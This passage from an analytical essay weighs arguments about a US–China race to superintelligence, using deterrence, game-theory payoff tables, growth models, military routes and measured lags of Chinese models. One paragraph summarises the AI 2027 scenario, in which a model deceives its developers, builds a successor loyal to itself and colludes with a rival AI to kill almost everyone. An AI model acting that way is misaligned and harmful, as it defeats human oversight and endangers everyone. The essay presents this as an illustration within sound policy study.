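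This affects followers more than leaders. A state trying to be first would still want all the compute it could get, and its data centres would be visible from space. MAIM might therefore deter the first attempt at superintelligence for a while, even as later attempts became easier to hide. Hendrycks and Khoja claim no more than this, and hope MAIM will hold for some years, until states can agree on something easier to verify. Hendrycks and colleagues also discuss inspections for a time when AI needs less compute. Inspectors would still have to know which buildings to visit, and the number of possible buildings could become very large if projects can start from open-weight models.

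### The Manhattan Trap

MAIM is meant to deter states from racing by threatening those that do. Three months before it appeared, Katzke and Futerman had argued that a rational state shouldn't want to race at all. They accepted the two assumptions that usually motivate a race: that the first state to build superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and value their own survival above everything else. They argued that these assumptions make racing extremely dangerous.

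The first danger is war. If superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power, China and Russia would see an American project as a threat to their existence, and might launch a limited attack on American data centres rather than accept permanent defeat. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to avoid this. China might not realise what superintelligence could do, but then it wouldn't be racing and the United States would have no need to. The United States might keep its project secret, which is unlikely given the scale. China might think it had a good chance of winning, but then the race would be too close for either side to be careful.

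Spying doesn't solve the problems with racing, because China can keep pace with the United States if it can steal American research and has more reason to attack if it can't.

The argument about Chinese awareness is somewhat hasty, because an American government could believe that China hasn't yet understood the stakes but will in a few years, and race to finish before then. Rendall and colleagues think such ignorance is quite likely, because policymakers tend to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. Rendall and colleagues also expect this ignorance to make preventive war less likely. But dismissing superintelligence would also make governments less careful about losing control of it.

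The second danger in *The Manhattan Trap* is loss of control. Losing control of a system that could defeat every army on Earth would be especially dangerous. Such a system would also be harder to control, because superintelligence would give one state a decisive advantage only if it improved too fast for any other country's AI to keep up, and that would leave researchers very little time to develop new safety methods. If progress is slow, loss of control is less of a worry, but a decisive advantage is also less likely.

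The third danger is to democracy. A system strong enough to dominate other countries would also give the few people who controlled it power over their own country, and would make a coup much easier. Katzke and Futerman point out that an American project, built quickly and in secret to defend liberal democracy, might end it. A Chinese victory could still be worse, since a democracy has at least some chance of restraining the people in charge, but an American victory is worth less than supporters of a race usually assume.

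The critique applies only to people who hold both assumptions. It is not an argument against the Action Plan's aim of a stronger economy and better armed forces. Whether superintelligence would give lasting dominance is a separate question.

AI 2027, a scenario published by Kokotajlo and four co-authors in April 2025, turns a similar argument into a story. In its race branch, a fictional American company finds signs that its best model is deceiving it. The Americans carry on because a Chinese company, helped by stolen weights, is only about two months behind. The model then builds a successor that is loyal to the model, and the American and Chinese systems eventually make a deal with each other and kill almost everyone. In the other branch, the Americans slow down. The story illustrates the pressure to continue despite warning signs, but it is not evidence that any of these events will happen.

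### A prisoner's dilemma or a trust dilemma

A race may be hard to avoid even if it is bad for everyone. People who think so usually think of it as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does. Katzke and Futerman think a race to superintelligence is instead a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does. The table below shows their payoffs, with the American payoff first in each cell.

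| Trust dilemma | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US holds back | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| US races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

If China holds back, the United States gets 10 by also holding back and only 2 by racing. If China races, the United States gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. The two stable outcomes are therefore that both hold back or both race, since in either case neither side can do better by changing only its own choice.

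If a state that raced alone got 12 instead of 2, and the other payoffs stayed the same, this game would be a prisoner's dilemma, which Katzke and Futerman describe only in words.

| Prisoner's dilemma | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US holds back | 10, 10 | 0, 12 |
| US races | 12, 0 | 1, 1 |

Now the United States and China each do better by racing, whatever the other does. So both race and get 1, although both would have preferred 10. The disagreement is therefore about what winning alone is worth. Aschenbrenner thought it was worth a great deal, while Katzke and Futerman think it is worth little because it brings war, loss of control or the end of democracy.

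In a trust dilemma, holding back can be a state's better choice even if it isn't certain that the other side will hold back too. If *p* is the chance that China holds back, the United States expects a payoff of 10*p* from holding back and 2*p* + (1 − *p*) from racing, so holding back is better when *p* is above 1/9, or about 11%. This is why Katzke and Futerman believe that inspections could prevent a race even if they were far from perfect.

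The 11% depends on invented payoffs, though, and one of them is doubtful. A state that holds back while its rival races gets 0, only one point less than if both race, even though the paper assumes that states regard being at a rival's mercy as the worst possible outcome. If that payoff is −20 instead, the game is still a trust dilemma, but the United States needs to be at least 72% sure that China will hold back.

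In another of their examples of this pressure, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't. If a Chinese superintelligence would be as bad for the United States as losing control of its own, the United States will build one. Inspections would change that decision only if they brought the chance of China building it below 10%.

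The threat of sabotage can also change the game. Suppose that, in the prisoner's dilemma above, a state racing alone gets 12 if it succeeds but only 1 if its rival wrecks the project. Once the chance of sabotage exceeds 2/11, or about 18%, racing alone is worth less than the 10 from mutual restraint, and the game becomes a trust dilemma. This partly answers Rehman's objection, because a state that abandons its project does gain something if its rival gives up as well. But the calculation ignores the risk that sabotage leads to war, which might make the rival unwilling to try it. Sabotage would also be less likely to succeed against cheap, well-hidden projects.

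Katzke and Futerman have a good argument that inspections are possible. Arms control often fails because an inspection thorough enough to detect cheating also reveals military secrets. It works best when the banned activity looks different from civilian work and plays no part in the rest of the economy. AI in general meets neither condition, but a superintelligence project that needs the world's largest data centres may meet both. Katzke and Futerman concede in a footnote that better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, could make control harder. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that wary states would accept a voluntary halt unless someone could both detect violations and stop them. Their view seems more realistic on this point, especially once a project no longer needs such large data centres.

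### When self-interest favours a moratorium

*The Manhattan Trap* gives each outcome a fixed payoff. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint not yet peer reviewed, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) calculated how bad a catastrophe would have to be before a selfish state chose to pause. In their model, each of two states chooses either to pause, which is perfectly safe, or to race, which ends in catastrophe 15% of the time if that state wins. Their choices depend on four quantities.

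- Δ is the leader's advantage in capability.
- *W* runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much the winner gains over the loser. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss 1 − *W*.
- *C* is the cost of catastrophe, which both states bear. If *C* is 2, a catastrophe is twice as bad as a safe win is good.
- *σ* measures how far luck can outweigh capability.

If both states make the same choice, the leader wins with probability *P* = 1/(1 + *e*^(−Δ/*σ*)). Two equal states each have a 50% chance of winning. If one of them races while the other pauses, and *σ* is 0.1, the racer's chance rises to 82%.

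Suppose the states are equal and the winner takes everything (*W* = 1). If China pauses, pausing is worth 0.5 to the United States, because that is its chance of a safe win. Racing is worth 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15*C*), because the United States wins 82% of the time and then faces a 15% risk of catastrophe. The two options are worth the same when *C* is about 1.6, and above that neither state gains by breaking a mutual pause. But if China is already racing, the United States does better by pausing only when *C* is above about 8.9.

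The same formulas give the thresholds in other cases.

| Case | A mutual pause is stable if *C* is above | Pausing pays even against a racing rival if *C* is above |
|---|---|---|
| Equal states, *W* = 1, *σ* = 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Equal states, *W* = 0.7, *σ* = 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| Equal states, *W* = 1, *σ* = 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Leader ahead by Δ = 0.2, *W* = 1, *σ* = 0.1 | 3.6 | 1.4 for the leader, 16.4 for the follower |

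For equal states in the first row, a race is the only stable outcome when *C* is below 1.6. Between 1.6 and 8.9 the states face a trust dilemma, and above 8.9 both pause regardless. A smaller prize or more luck makes a pause easier to sustain.

In the last row, where one state is well ahead, the leader pauses and the follower races when *C* is between 1.4 and 3.6, because the follower has a small chance of winning and can improve it only by taking risks. A mutual pause becomes stable only when *C* reaches 3.6, compared with 1.6 for equal states. So in this model, a follower that catches up through efficient training makes a mutual pause easier to keep, although the two states then have to trust each other. Models in which laboratories choose how careful to be often give the opposite result.

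Roussel and colleagues describe *σ* as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible. Their formulas don't quite support that, because the two states' chances of winning always add up to 100%, so one of them always succeeds. A state that pauses can still win, only more slowly and with no risk. Pausing in this sense is closer to careful development than to the ban the paper's title suggests. A real moratorium would require a state to give up the prize while the moratorium lasted.

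The largest uncertainty is *C*. If losing control would likely result in extinction, 1.6 seems a low threshold. But in the 10% and 20% example from *The Manhattan Trap*, Washington considers Chinese domination as bad as losing control, which means *C* = 0. Two equal states with that view would race. *The Manhattan Trap* can still recommend restraint because it also counts the risks of war and dictatorship, which Roussel and colleagues leave out.

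Roussel and colleagues believe that governments increasingly fear a catastrophe. They cite a poll in which 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe, and the declaration on AI risks that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in 2023. But the poll measured the views of the public rather than those of the governments that would negotiate a treaty, and most of the government actions that Roussel and colleagues cite predate Trump's second term. Rendall and colleagues find that his administration has shown little concern about whether a superintelligence would share human aims.

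### The triple risk, and whether there is a race

Rendall and colleagues published the most recent version of the case against racing in October 2026. The three risks in the paper's title are that the United States loses the race, that the race causes a war, and that humanity loses control of AI. The paper isn't fully independent of the other versions, since Leonard Dung co-wrote it as well as *Against racing to AGI* and the moratorium model.

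If the American government persuades China to join a race for superintelligence, it may lose a race that would not otherwise have happened. Rendall and his co-authors add that a race could lead to war because nobody can count AI capabilities as they count missiles, so two governments could each believe they were stronger and both be willing to fight. A government that believed it was falling behind might also let machines decide when to launch nuclear weapons. The Soviet "dead hand" system, built to automate part of that decision, is a precedent.

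Their main recommendation is that countries give away methods that make AI safer. This doesn't need a treaty, because no country wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, the locks that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. Sharing safety methods is probably the most practical proposal in the debate, because it works even if the other side is racing. Its drawback is that states would be readier to race, though each race would be safer. In the moratorium model, reducing the risk of a catastrophe from 15% to 5% raises the threshold for a stable pause between equal states from 1.6 to 2.9. Cheaper training also limits what any agreement on restrictions can do, since Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually make superintelligence possible on widely available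 hardware.

They also doubt that a race to superintelligence has begun. China doesn't talk or behave in public as if it were trying to get there first, and neither country has imposed secrecy like that of the nuclear arms race. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who warned in 2018 about the language of a race, as concluding that the story is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Much of the lobbying comes from American technology companies, which benefit from light regulation and government support. On this view, "race" is a misleading name for a rivalry mostly about trade, industry and prestige, and using it could push China into the contest Americans fear.

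Roussel and colleagues mention that in 2025 Eddie Wu, the head of Alibaba, announced a plan for reaching superintelligence, backed by more than $53 billion of investment. Alibaba's plan is not government policy, but the Chinese government could quickly adopt the same goal if it became convinced that superintelligence was near. Both countries could also reach the start of an intelligence explosion without either deciding to race, because companies competing to sell the best programming assistant are also building systems that can do AI research.

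This is a strong reason to watch what Chinese laboratories can do, but a weaker reason for the United States to race. Whether the United States should race depends on China's intentions in a trust dilemma, but not in a prisoner's dilemma. If China is not racing, then by Katzke and Futerman's payoffs, an American government that starts a race gives up an outcome worth 10 for one worth 2, which falls to 1 if China responds.

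## Whether an early lead would last, 2025 and 2026

How much a country would gain by reaching superintelligence first depends on how long its lead would last. At the current pace of progress, a lead of a few months gives little advantage. The top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has been rising by about 15 points a year, so a four-month lead is about 5 points, roughly the gap between GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp. If progress were ten times faster, the same lead would be about 50 points, or about twice the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

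But the lag might not stay at four months. If both countries sped up tenfold together, because they used the same methods, the follower would make up 5 points in 12 days. The gap would reach 50 points only if the leader sped up alone. If the leader's pace rose to 150 points a year while the follower's stayed at 15, the leader would gain 50 points in four months and the follower 5, widening the gap from 5 points to 50. If the follower then sped up to the same pace, the gap would stay at 50. A short lead can therefore become a large one if AI research starts to speed itself up and the follower can't quickly copy whatever caused the speedup.

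### Whether AI research is speeding itself up

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) worked out how strong this effect would have to be for AI progress to keep getting faster even when the number of researchers and chips stays the same. They call this self-sustaining acceleration. Automating all AI research would not guarantee it, because the difficulty of finding new ideas may grow faster than the machines improve. In their model, acceleration is self-sustaining when the product of three numbers is greater than 1.

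1. The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Both have roughly tripled each year, so this number is about 1.
2. The research gain is how much more productive AI research becomes when AI improves by one point on the Epoch index.
3. The capability gain is how many index points better algorithms bring. It is about 6.5, which means that a tenfold rise in efficiency adds about 15 points.

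For progress to keep accelerating without more people and chips, the research gain therefore has to be at least 1/6.5, or about 15% per point. Cunningham and colleagues estimate it at about 9% since coding agents arrived, based on what AI engineers say about their own productivity, and they think it has been rising. Multiplying 9% by 6.5 gives about 0.6, which is below the required 1, so AI is helping to improve AI but not enough to sustain the acceleration by itself.

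This result depends heavily on uncertain inputs. Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithmic efficiency triples each year, but they also list an estimate of tenfold. If the tenfold estimate is right and research effort still triples, the return to research is 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7% per point, which AI has already passed. But research effort may also be growing faster, which would raise the threshold again. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

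The evidence on productivity is no firmer. Technical workers surveyed by METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, thought AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, while Anthropic reported a roughly fourfold gain from its Claude Mythos Preview model. Anthropic's engineers were merging about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. None of these figures measures how much faster AI improves, and merging more code doesn't necessarily mean making more progress. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that it had found no sustained doubling in the pace of AI development.

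An acceleration could also stop soon after it starts. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half the compute, and AI makes one of them 100 times more efficient but can't improve the other. The compute needed for training falls by only about half, and further progress then has to come from the process that AI can't improve. Cunningham and colleagues think short accelerations like this are likely, because AI is better at some parts of research than others.

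The acceleration might also be narrow. AI could become extremely good at problems whose answers a computer can check, such as making code run faster, without becoming much better at managing a factory or planning a war. A lead of 50 index points would then be less useful to a government than it sounds.

Rivals may find it hard to tell when a self-sustaining acceleration has begun. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes the process with a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for infections. The number compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which further progress gets harder. When it is above 1, the effects of each improvement compound from one generation of AI to the next. A developer can pass 1 before its progress visibly speeds up, and progress can also be fast below 1, for example because a company is buying many more chips. A government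 that judges its rival only by benchmark scores could therefore miss the change or react to one that hasn't happened.

### RAND's model of a lasting economic lead

Even without self-accelerating research, a lead might last if it made the leader richer and the leader spent the money on staying ahead. Sytsma (2026) modelled this for RAND in *Decisive Economic Advantage*. The title adapts Bostrom's "decisive strategic advantage" to mean an economic lead that keeps widening until the follower has no realistic way to restore the balance.

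The model has two blocs, a leader and a follower. It tracks the gaps between them in the quality of their AI (*x*), in how widely they use it (*z*) and in the hardware they have to run it on (*h*). Together with ordinary capital such as factories, these determine the gap in income (*y*). Sytsma measures each gap as a logarithm, so 0 means the blocs are level. The leader gets a head start of 3 to 24 months. Once that has faded, and as long as hardware is plentiful, the gaps change each year as follows:

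change in *x* = *ax* + *βz*

change in *z* = *ρx* + *dz*

change in *h* = *μy* + *kh*

The numbers *a*, *d* and *k* give the rate at which each gap would grow or shrink by itself. A negative rate means that the follower tends to catch up. At *a* = −0.14, half of any lead in quality would disappear in five years. The other numbers measure how one gap affects another. Companies learn from using AI, so wider use improves quality (*β*). Better AI attracts more users (*ρ*), and a richer bloc buys more hardware (*μ*).

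If hardware is scarce, the leader can use AI only as widely as its hardware allows, so *h* replaces *z* in the first equation. Whether a lead lasts then depends on three conditions.

- If *a* is positive, better AI speeds up AI research by enough to outweigh copying, and the lead always widens in the end. Sytsma calls this an intelligence explosion.
- If *a* is negative and hardware is plentiful, the lead widens when *βρ* is greater than *ad*. He calls this the development flywheel, in which wider use improves the AI and better AI spreads further.
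- If *a* is negative and hardware is scarce, the lead widens when *βμ* is greater than *a*(*k* + *μ*). The leader's income buys hardware, which lets it use and improve its AI more than the follower can.

Sytsma chose four sets of values to illustrate different futures. The last two columns below come from applying his conditions to these values, assuming that investment responds quickly to differences in productivity.

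| Case | *a* | *β* | *ρ* | *μ* | If hardware is plentiful | If hardware is scarce |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling wall | −0.25 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.01 | Lead closes | Lead closes |
| Stable gap | −0.15 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.05 | Lead widens | Lead closes very slowly |
| Development flywheel | −0.20 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.10 | Lead widens | Lead widens |
| Intelligence explosion | +0.10 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.15 | Lead widens | Lead widens |

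(*d* and *k* equal *a* in the first three cases and are −0.10 in the last.)

The gap is stable only because hardware is scarce. Under those conditions the lead takes about 30 years to halve, but it grows if hardware is plentiful. A chip shortage can therefore hold back the leader as well as the follower, unless the leader is rich enough to buy the chips it needs anyway.

Sytsma also ran 4,000 simulations with values drawn at random from wide ranges. The length of the head start made almost no difference to whether the lead lasted. When investment responded quickly, the lead closed in 20% of runs after a three-month head start and in 22% after a 24-month one. But a longer head start made very large leads more common. The leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years in 46% of runs with the three-month head start and in 62% with the 24-month one. If the two started with equal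 incomes, the leader would have to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster for 20 years to reach that ratio.

In this model, a small lead can become permanent. But the percentages depend on the range Sytsma chose for *a*, so they are not probabilities. Values were drawn evenly from −0.30 to +0.50, so about five runs in eight had a positive *a*, which builds in an intelligence explosion from the start. The income gap reached 100-fold in 2,024 runs. Of these, 1,942 had a positive *a*, nearly four-fifths of all positive runs, and 82 had a negative *a*, about one in eighteen of the roughly 1,500 negative runs.

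The upper limit of 0.50 is largely a guess. Sytsma assumed that automated research would make software progress four times as fast, that half of this progress would matter for the general quality of AI, and that the follower could copy all but a quarter of the speed-up. If the follower could copy nine-tenths of it, the same calculation would give about 0.2. The most important number in the model therefore depends on how easily rivals can copy, which is what the two sides of the argument disagree about.

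Even a self-reinforcing lead took a long time to become overwhelming. In a shorter account for general readers, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma gives a median time of about 10 years to reach a 100-fold gap with an intelligence explosion, and 14.5 years without one. The fastest runs took about three years.

He tested what the follower could do once the leader was five times as rich. One policy combined tight controls on advanced chips with limits on how fast the leader could build more hardware. Its strongest version prevented a 100-fold gap in 93% of the cases without an intelligence explosion but in only 12% of those with one. Keeping the leader's AI out of other countries' markets prevented such a gap in 19% of the cases without an explosion and less than 1% of those with one. Both policies generally worked better if the follower acted sooner. But a follower can use the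 first policy only if it controls something the leader needs. If it were behind, the United States could use that policy far more easily than China could in the same position.

The model covers income but not military power or alliances. It assumes that AI can do any job a person can do and that nobody loses control of it. A country 100 times as rich as its rival could afford much larger forces, but a rival that already had nuclear weapons would still have them.

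### Adoption against invention

Adoption is important in Sytsma's model, and some historians of technology think it matters more than invention. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that technologies with many uses, such as electricity, change the balance of power through decades of adoption across the economy, and that the country that spreads such a technology best gains more than the one that makes the breakthrough. Germany led the world in chemicals in the late nineteenth century, but the United States overtook Britain because American industry adopted machine tools more widely and had more engineers who knew how to use them. A century later, Japan led in parts of the electronics industry but never overtook the United States, which used computers more widely.

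If AI follows this pattern, having the best model four months early matters little. A country would gain more from having thousands of hospitals, factories and local governments that know how to use a good model, even if it isn't the best. Low-cost open-weight models help with that, wherever they come from. Ding has argued that China is weaker at spreading technology than at inventing it, but Sytsma thinks China's record of building and deploying at scale could give it a lasting advantage without the best models.

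Believers in a first-mover advantage can reply that AI, unlike electricity, could do much of the work of its own adoption. Electric motors could not redesign factories, and American industry needed decades to train people who could. A superintelligence could write the new software, plan the new factory and instruct the workers in an afternoon. This is a good reply for work done on computers, but a weaker one for physical work. Sytsma cites estimates that a chip factory takes 2.5 to 6.5 years to build and a data centre 1.25 to 5.5 years, and better plans would remove only part of that delay. Ding's historical cases can't show what happens when a new technology can invent the next one.

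### Could one country outgrow the rest?

A country might be able to dominate the world without fighting anyone, by outgrowing everyone else. Tom Davidson explores this possibility in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), which he describes as speculative. Countries today tend to grow at similar exponential rates, so an economy twice the size of another stays twice its size. Davidson argues that AGI could change this, because a country could turn its output directly into more workers by building more computers and robots. Those workers would produce more output, and growth would keep getting faster. He notes that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth that much.

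His example uses the equation

*Y* = *Y*₀ / (1 − *kY*₀*t*)

where *Y*₀ is a country's output at the start, *t* is time and *k* is a constant. Suppose one country starts with an output of 2 and another with 1. By the time the smaller economy has grown by half, to 1.5, the larger one has tripled to 6. It was twice as big and is now four times as big, although both follow the same equation.

Trade weakens the argument, because the United States produces about a quarter of the world's output and the countries that produce the rest could trade among themselves and grow faster. A country would need more than half of world output to outgrow everyone else. Davidson thinks one country could reach that share, since Britain's share of the world economy rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution and a comparable gain would take the United States to about 70%. The United States and its allies together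 already produce more than half.

No country is self-sufficient. Advanced chips require machines and materials from many countries, including equipment from the Dutch company ASML that no other company can yet make. Cutting off trade suddenly would hurt the leader too. Davidson considers this a small obstacle, because if output eventually doubled every year or even every week, a country could soon make up the loss.

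He takes copying more seriously. A country at the frontier has to discover new technology, while others can take apart its robots, hire its former employees or train their own AI on the answers its companies sell. Those companies would also want to sell abroad, because much of the world's manual labour and industrial equipment is outside the United States. An American AI company could earn a great deal by having its AI show German workers how to build robots in German factories, and those robots could then build the next generation there.

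To prevent this, the American government would have to accept lower growth and stop its companies from making profitable sales. Davidson concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest, but only through a large and well-coordinated effort to prevent copying. He thinks the most likely version is that the United States and its allies form a bloc and extend today's chip controls to outgrow authoritarian countries. Another possibility is that a small group seizes power and uses obedient AI to control what companies sell.

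A commenter on the LessWrong version of *could one country outgrow the rest of the world* thought secrecy would become much easier once AI systems did all the research. No human researcher would know anything worth stealing, and a spy couldn't get a job in a company made up of AI systems in a data centre. On this view, even a small country could outgrow the world with a head start of years, or perhaps months, as long as nobody attacked it or cut off its trade. The argument is strong for the methods used to build AI but weaker for the products, because a robot sold abroad can still be taken apart. A country that sold nothing could keep its secrets, but it would give up the income that was supposed to make it dominant.

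Space might offer a way around these limits. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that controlled the rest of the solar system would be far richer than any other. Davidson doubts that space would make a country dominant unless a modest lead were enough to claim nearly all of it. Otherwise, space would mainly help an already dominant country stay dominant.

### Military routes

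A country can be much more powerful than another and still be unable to control it. The United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq but did not get the governments it wanted. Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, doubts that the United States could build an AI that gives it a decisive advantage soon enough to justify the investment. He treats this as a separate question from whether such an AI is possible. If the United States raced and gained only a partial advantage over China, both countries could end up in a standoff like the Cold War, with more dangerous weapons.

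Alex Weisiger, who studies war, reached a similar conclusion in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), written for Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania. He argues that the first owner of AGI would have real military advantages, but smaller ones than people expect. He says he can't judge how soon AGI might arrive.

Intelligence doesn't guarantee victory over an unpredictable opponent. In rock, paper, scissors, even the cleverest player wins only a third of the rounds on average against someone who chooses at random. Armies also try to be unpredictable. Germany famously outwitted and defeated France in 1940, but the German army could have been cut off if the French and British had understood the plan sooner. Even if a superior intelligence found the best gamble available, it could still lose.

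**Cyber attack** is the route best suited to a short lead because it needs the least construction. The attacker needs an AI that can find flaws in a rival's computers, access to the ones that matter, and enough knowledge of them to disable the rival's forces all at once. The AI could do much of the search for flaws in days or weeks, but getting into military networks and testing the attack undetected could take much longer.

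Weisiger accepts that cyber attack is where AGI could most plausibly outdo people by a wide margin. But no cyber attack has yet disabled a whole society, even though Russia has had strong reasons to try in Ukraine. A rival can repair flaws and keep its most important systems disconnected from outside networks, which is called air gapping. Weisiger says that an AGI would have no reliable way around this. That may be too confident, because an attacker can tamper with software and equipment before people carry them into an isolated network. Still, the attacker would need to get into nearly all the important systems, and some would be difficult to reach from a data centre at any level of intelligence.

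**Disarming a nuclear power** would take far more. The attacker would have to find the rival's hidden submarines and mobile launchers, hit them almost simultaneously, and shoot down any missile that survived. AI might help interpret sensor data, but the attacker would also need large numbers of sensors, missiles and interceptors. Building and testing these would probably take years with today's industry, and the rival would see much of the work.

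The rival has the easier task. Weisiger points out that hiding nuclear weapons is easier than finding them, launching them is easier than stopping them, and the harm from one explosion in a large city could outweigh the benefits of any victory. If a country has 300 warheads and an attack has an independent 99% chance of destroying each one, the probability that at least one survives is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. If the chance of destroying each warhead rises to 99.9%, that probability is still about 26%. A country that feels threatened can also build more warheads, move them more often or prepare to launch them sooner, though preparing to launch sooner would make an accidental war more likely.

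The calculation assumes that each warhead survives or fails independently. A cyber attack on the system that sends launch orders could stop all 300 at once, so combining the two routes is more dangerous than using either alone. But the attacker couldn't fully test such an attack beforehand, and could lose several cities if it failed. Weisiger finds it almost impossible to imagine rational leaders taking that risk. An AI that had escaped human control might judge the risk differently, but then the country that built it would not have won.

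**New weapons** are the hardest route to assess, because nobody knows what a superintelligence might invent. Suggestions usually include drone swarms that overwhelm local defences and sensors that reveal everything on a battlefield. The leader would need to design the weapon, test it, build factories for it and train its forces to use it. AI could greatly shorten the design work. Manufacturing would still take months or years at first, although Davidson thinks robots and other physical equipment might eventually double in number within weeks.

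In Ukraine, each side has answered the other's drones with jamming and nets. Weisiger expects the same with weapons designed by AI. Any weapon that gave one side a clear advantage would become the other side's main target, so an army would constantly need replacements, and its strength would depend on how fast its factories could supply them. He also thinks much of the benefit of machine speed will arrive before AGI, so a modern army with ordinary AI would be at less of a disadvantage against an opponent with AGI than an army with no AI would be.

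His evidence comes from wars in which both sides had human engineers. If a superintelligence produced a new weapon every week, a rival could still be working on a defence against the first when the tenth arrived. Nuclear deterrence would then be the rival's best protection, because it doesn't require matching each new weapon. It would protect the country's survival, but not necessarily its interests in places such as the South China Sea.

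A country that won a war would still have to govern the people it occupied. Weisiger doubts that AI could write propaganda persuasive enough to make people act against their core interests. People under occupation might become harder to govern if they suspected that every friendly message came from a foreign AI.

### What copying can and cannot close

Copying helps a follower most when the leader needs a long time to use its lead. If the leader needs two years to turn a new design into a large stock of weapons, a follower that obtains the design four months later can begin building before the leader has finished. The country with more factories may then end up with more weapons, even if the other country invented them. Relatedly, Davidson thinks that if China came to lead in AI, it might produce more than half of world output, especially if developing superintelligence required an enormous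 industrial build-up.

Copying can also weaken the development flywheel. In Sytsma's example, the leader learns so much from its users that its lead widens even though any advantage in quality has a half-life of three and a half years. If copying cut that half-life to about nine months, the lead would close when hardware was scarce. If hardware was plentiful, the half-life would have to fall to about two months. Chinese models have recently matched American ones within months, so a nine-month half-life looks possible, but a two-month one looks much harder to reach.

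Copying does not give a follower the hardware to run what it has copied. If two countries have the same model, the one with fourteen times the computing power can run about fourteen times as many copies, and so do far more research and other work. Sytsma makes this point about DeepSeek, whose efficient methods narrowed the gap in model quality without closing the gaps in use or infrastructure.

The leader could launch a cyber attack before a follower has copied its model. A follower that will have an equally good model in four months can't use it to repair its networks today. If the leader waits, the follower can find and fix many of the same flaws, so a short lead gives a leader willing to attack a reason to do so early. The follower's best defences are those it can prepare without the leader's model, such as isolated networks and nuclear forces that don't depend on a single chain of command.

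Finally, distillation works because companies sell access to their best models, which lets rivals train on the answers. If a leader kept its most capable model for its own research, rivals would have to steal the model or rediscover the methods behind it. The leader would lose sales, but it might value the head start more if each advance in its research were speeding up the next.

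## How far Chinese models trail and what they cost, 2026

The value of a lead depends on how quickly rivals catch up. Estimates of how far Chinese models trailed in 2026 ranged from about five weeks to eight months, partly because some compare the best open-weight model, which anyone can download, with the best closed model, while others compare the best Chinese model with the best American one. The leading open-weight models of 2026 were Chinese, so both comparisons often involve the same two models. They can also involve different ones, because Alibaba keeps the weights of some models private and a few American companies publish theirs.

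Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of its research on the subject, puts the average lag of open-weight models behind closed ones at about three months in October 2025 and four months between January and May 2026. Epoch AI also gives an average of seven months for China's lag behind the United States, but that average starts in 2023 and includes the long wait for a Chinese model that could beat GPT-4. The seven-month and four-month averages cover different periods and compare different groups of models, so they don't show that China nearly halved its lag.

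Governments have also tested Chinese models. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) evaluated DeepSeek's V4 Pro, released in April. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) covers a model released in June by Z.ai, a Beijing company formerly called Zhipu AI. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), compares the hacking skills of both models with those of closed ones.

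*How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) calculates the lag of open-weight models, and *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) does the same for Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced in July. Both blog posts use the Intelligence Index, a weighted average of test scores by which the company Artificial Analysis ranks models.

| Comparison | Model | Test | Source | Months behind |
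|---|---|---|---|---|
| China and US | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five fields | CAISI | 8 |
| China and US | GLM-5.2 | Four fields | CAISI | 6 |
| China and US | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | CAISI | 4 |
| Open and closed | GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks | AISI | 4 |
| Open and closed | GLM-5.2 | Long simulated attacks | AISI | Just under 7 |
| Open and closed | GLM-5.2 | Artificial Analysis index | yaroslavvb | 3.4 |
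| China and US | Kimi K3 | Artificial Analysis index | scaling01 | 1.2 to 1.6 |
| China and US | Kimi K3 | Epoch index, estimated | scaling01 | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| Open and closed | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | Epoch AI | 6 to 7 |

GLM-5.2 alone was anywhere from three and a half to nearly seven months behind, depending on the test.

### Why the estimates differ

CAISI's method comes from the scoring of exams. Each model has a capability *θ*, each task has a difficulty *δ*, and the model solves the task with probability

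*p* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−(*θ* − *δ*)))

CAISI finds the values that best fit all the results, giving each field equal weight, and converts them to a scale on which every additional 400 points multiplies a model's odds of success by ten. V4 Pro scored 800, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, Opus 4.6 should succeed about 76% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%.

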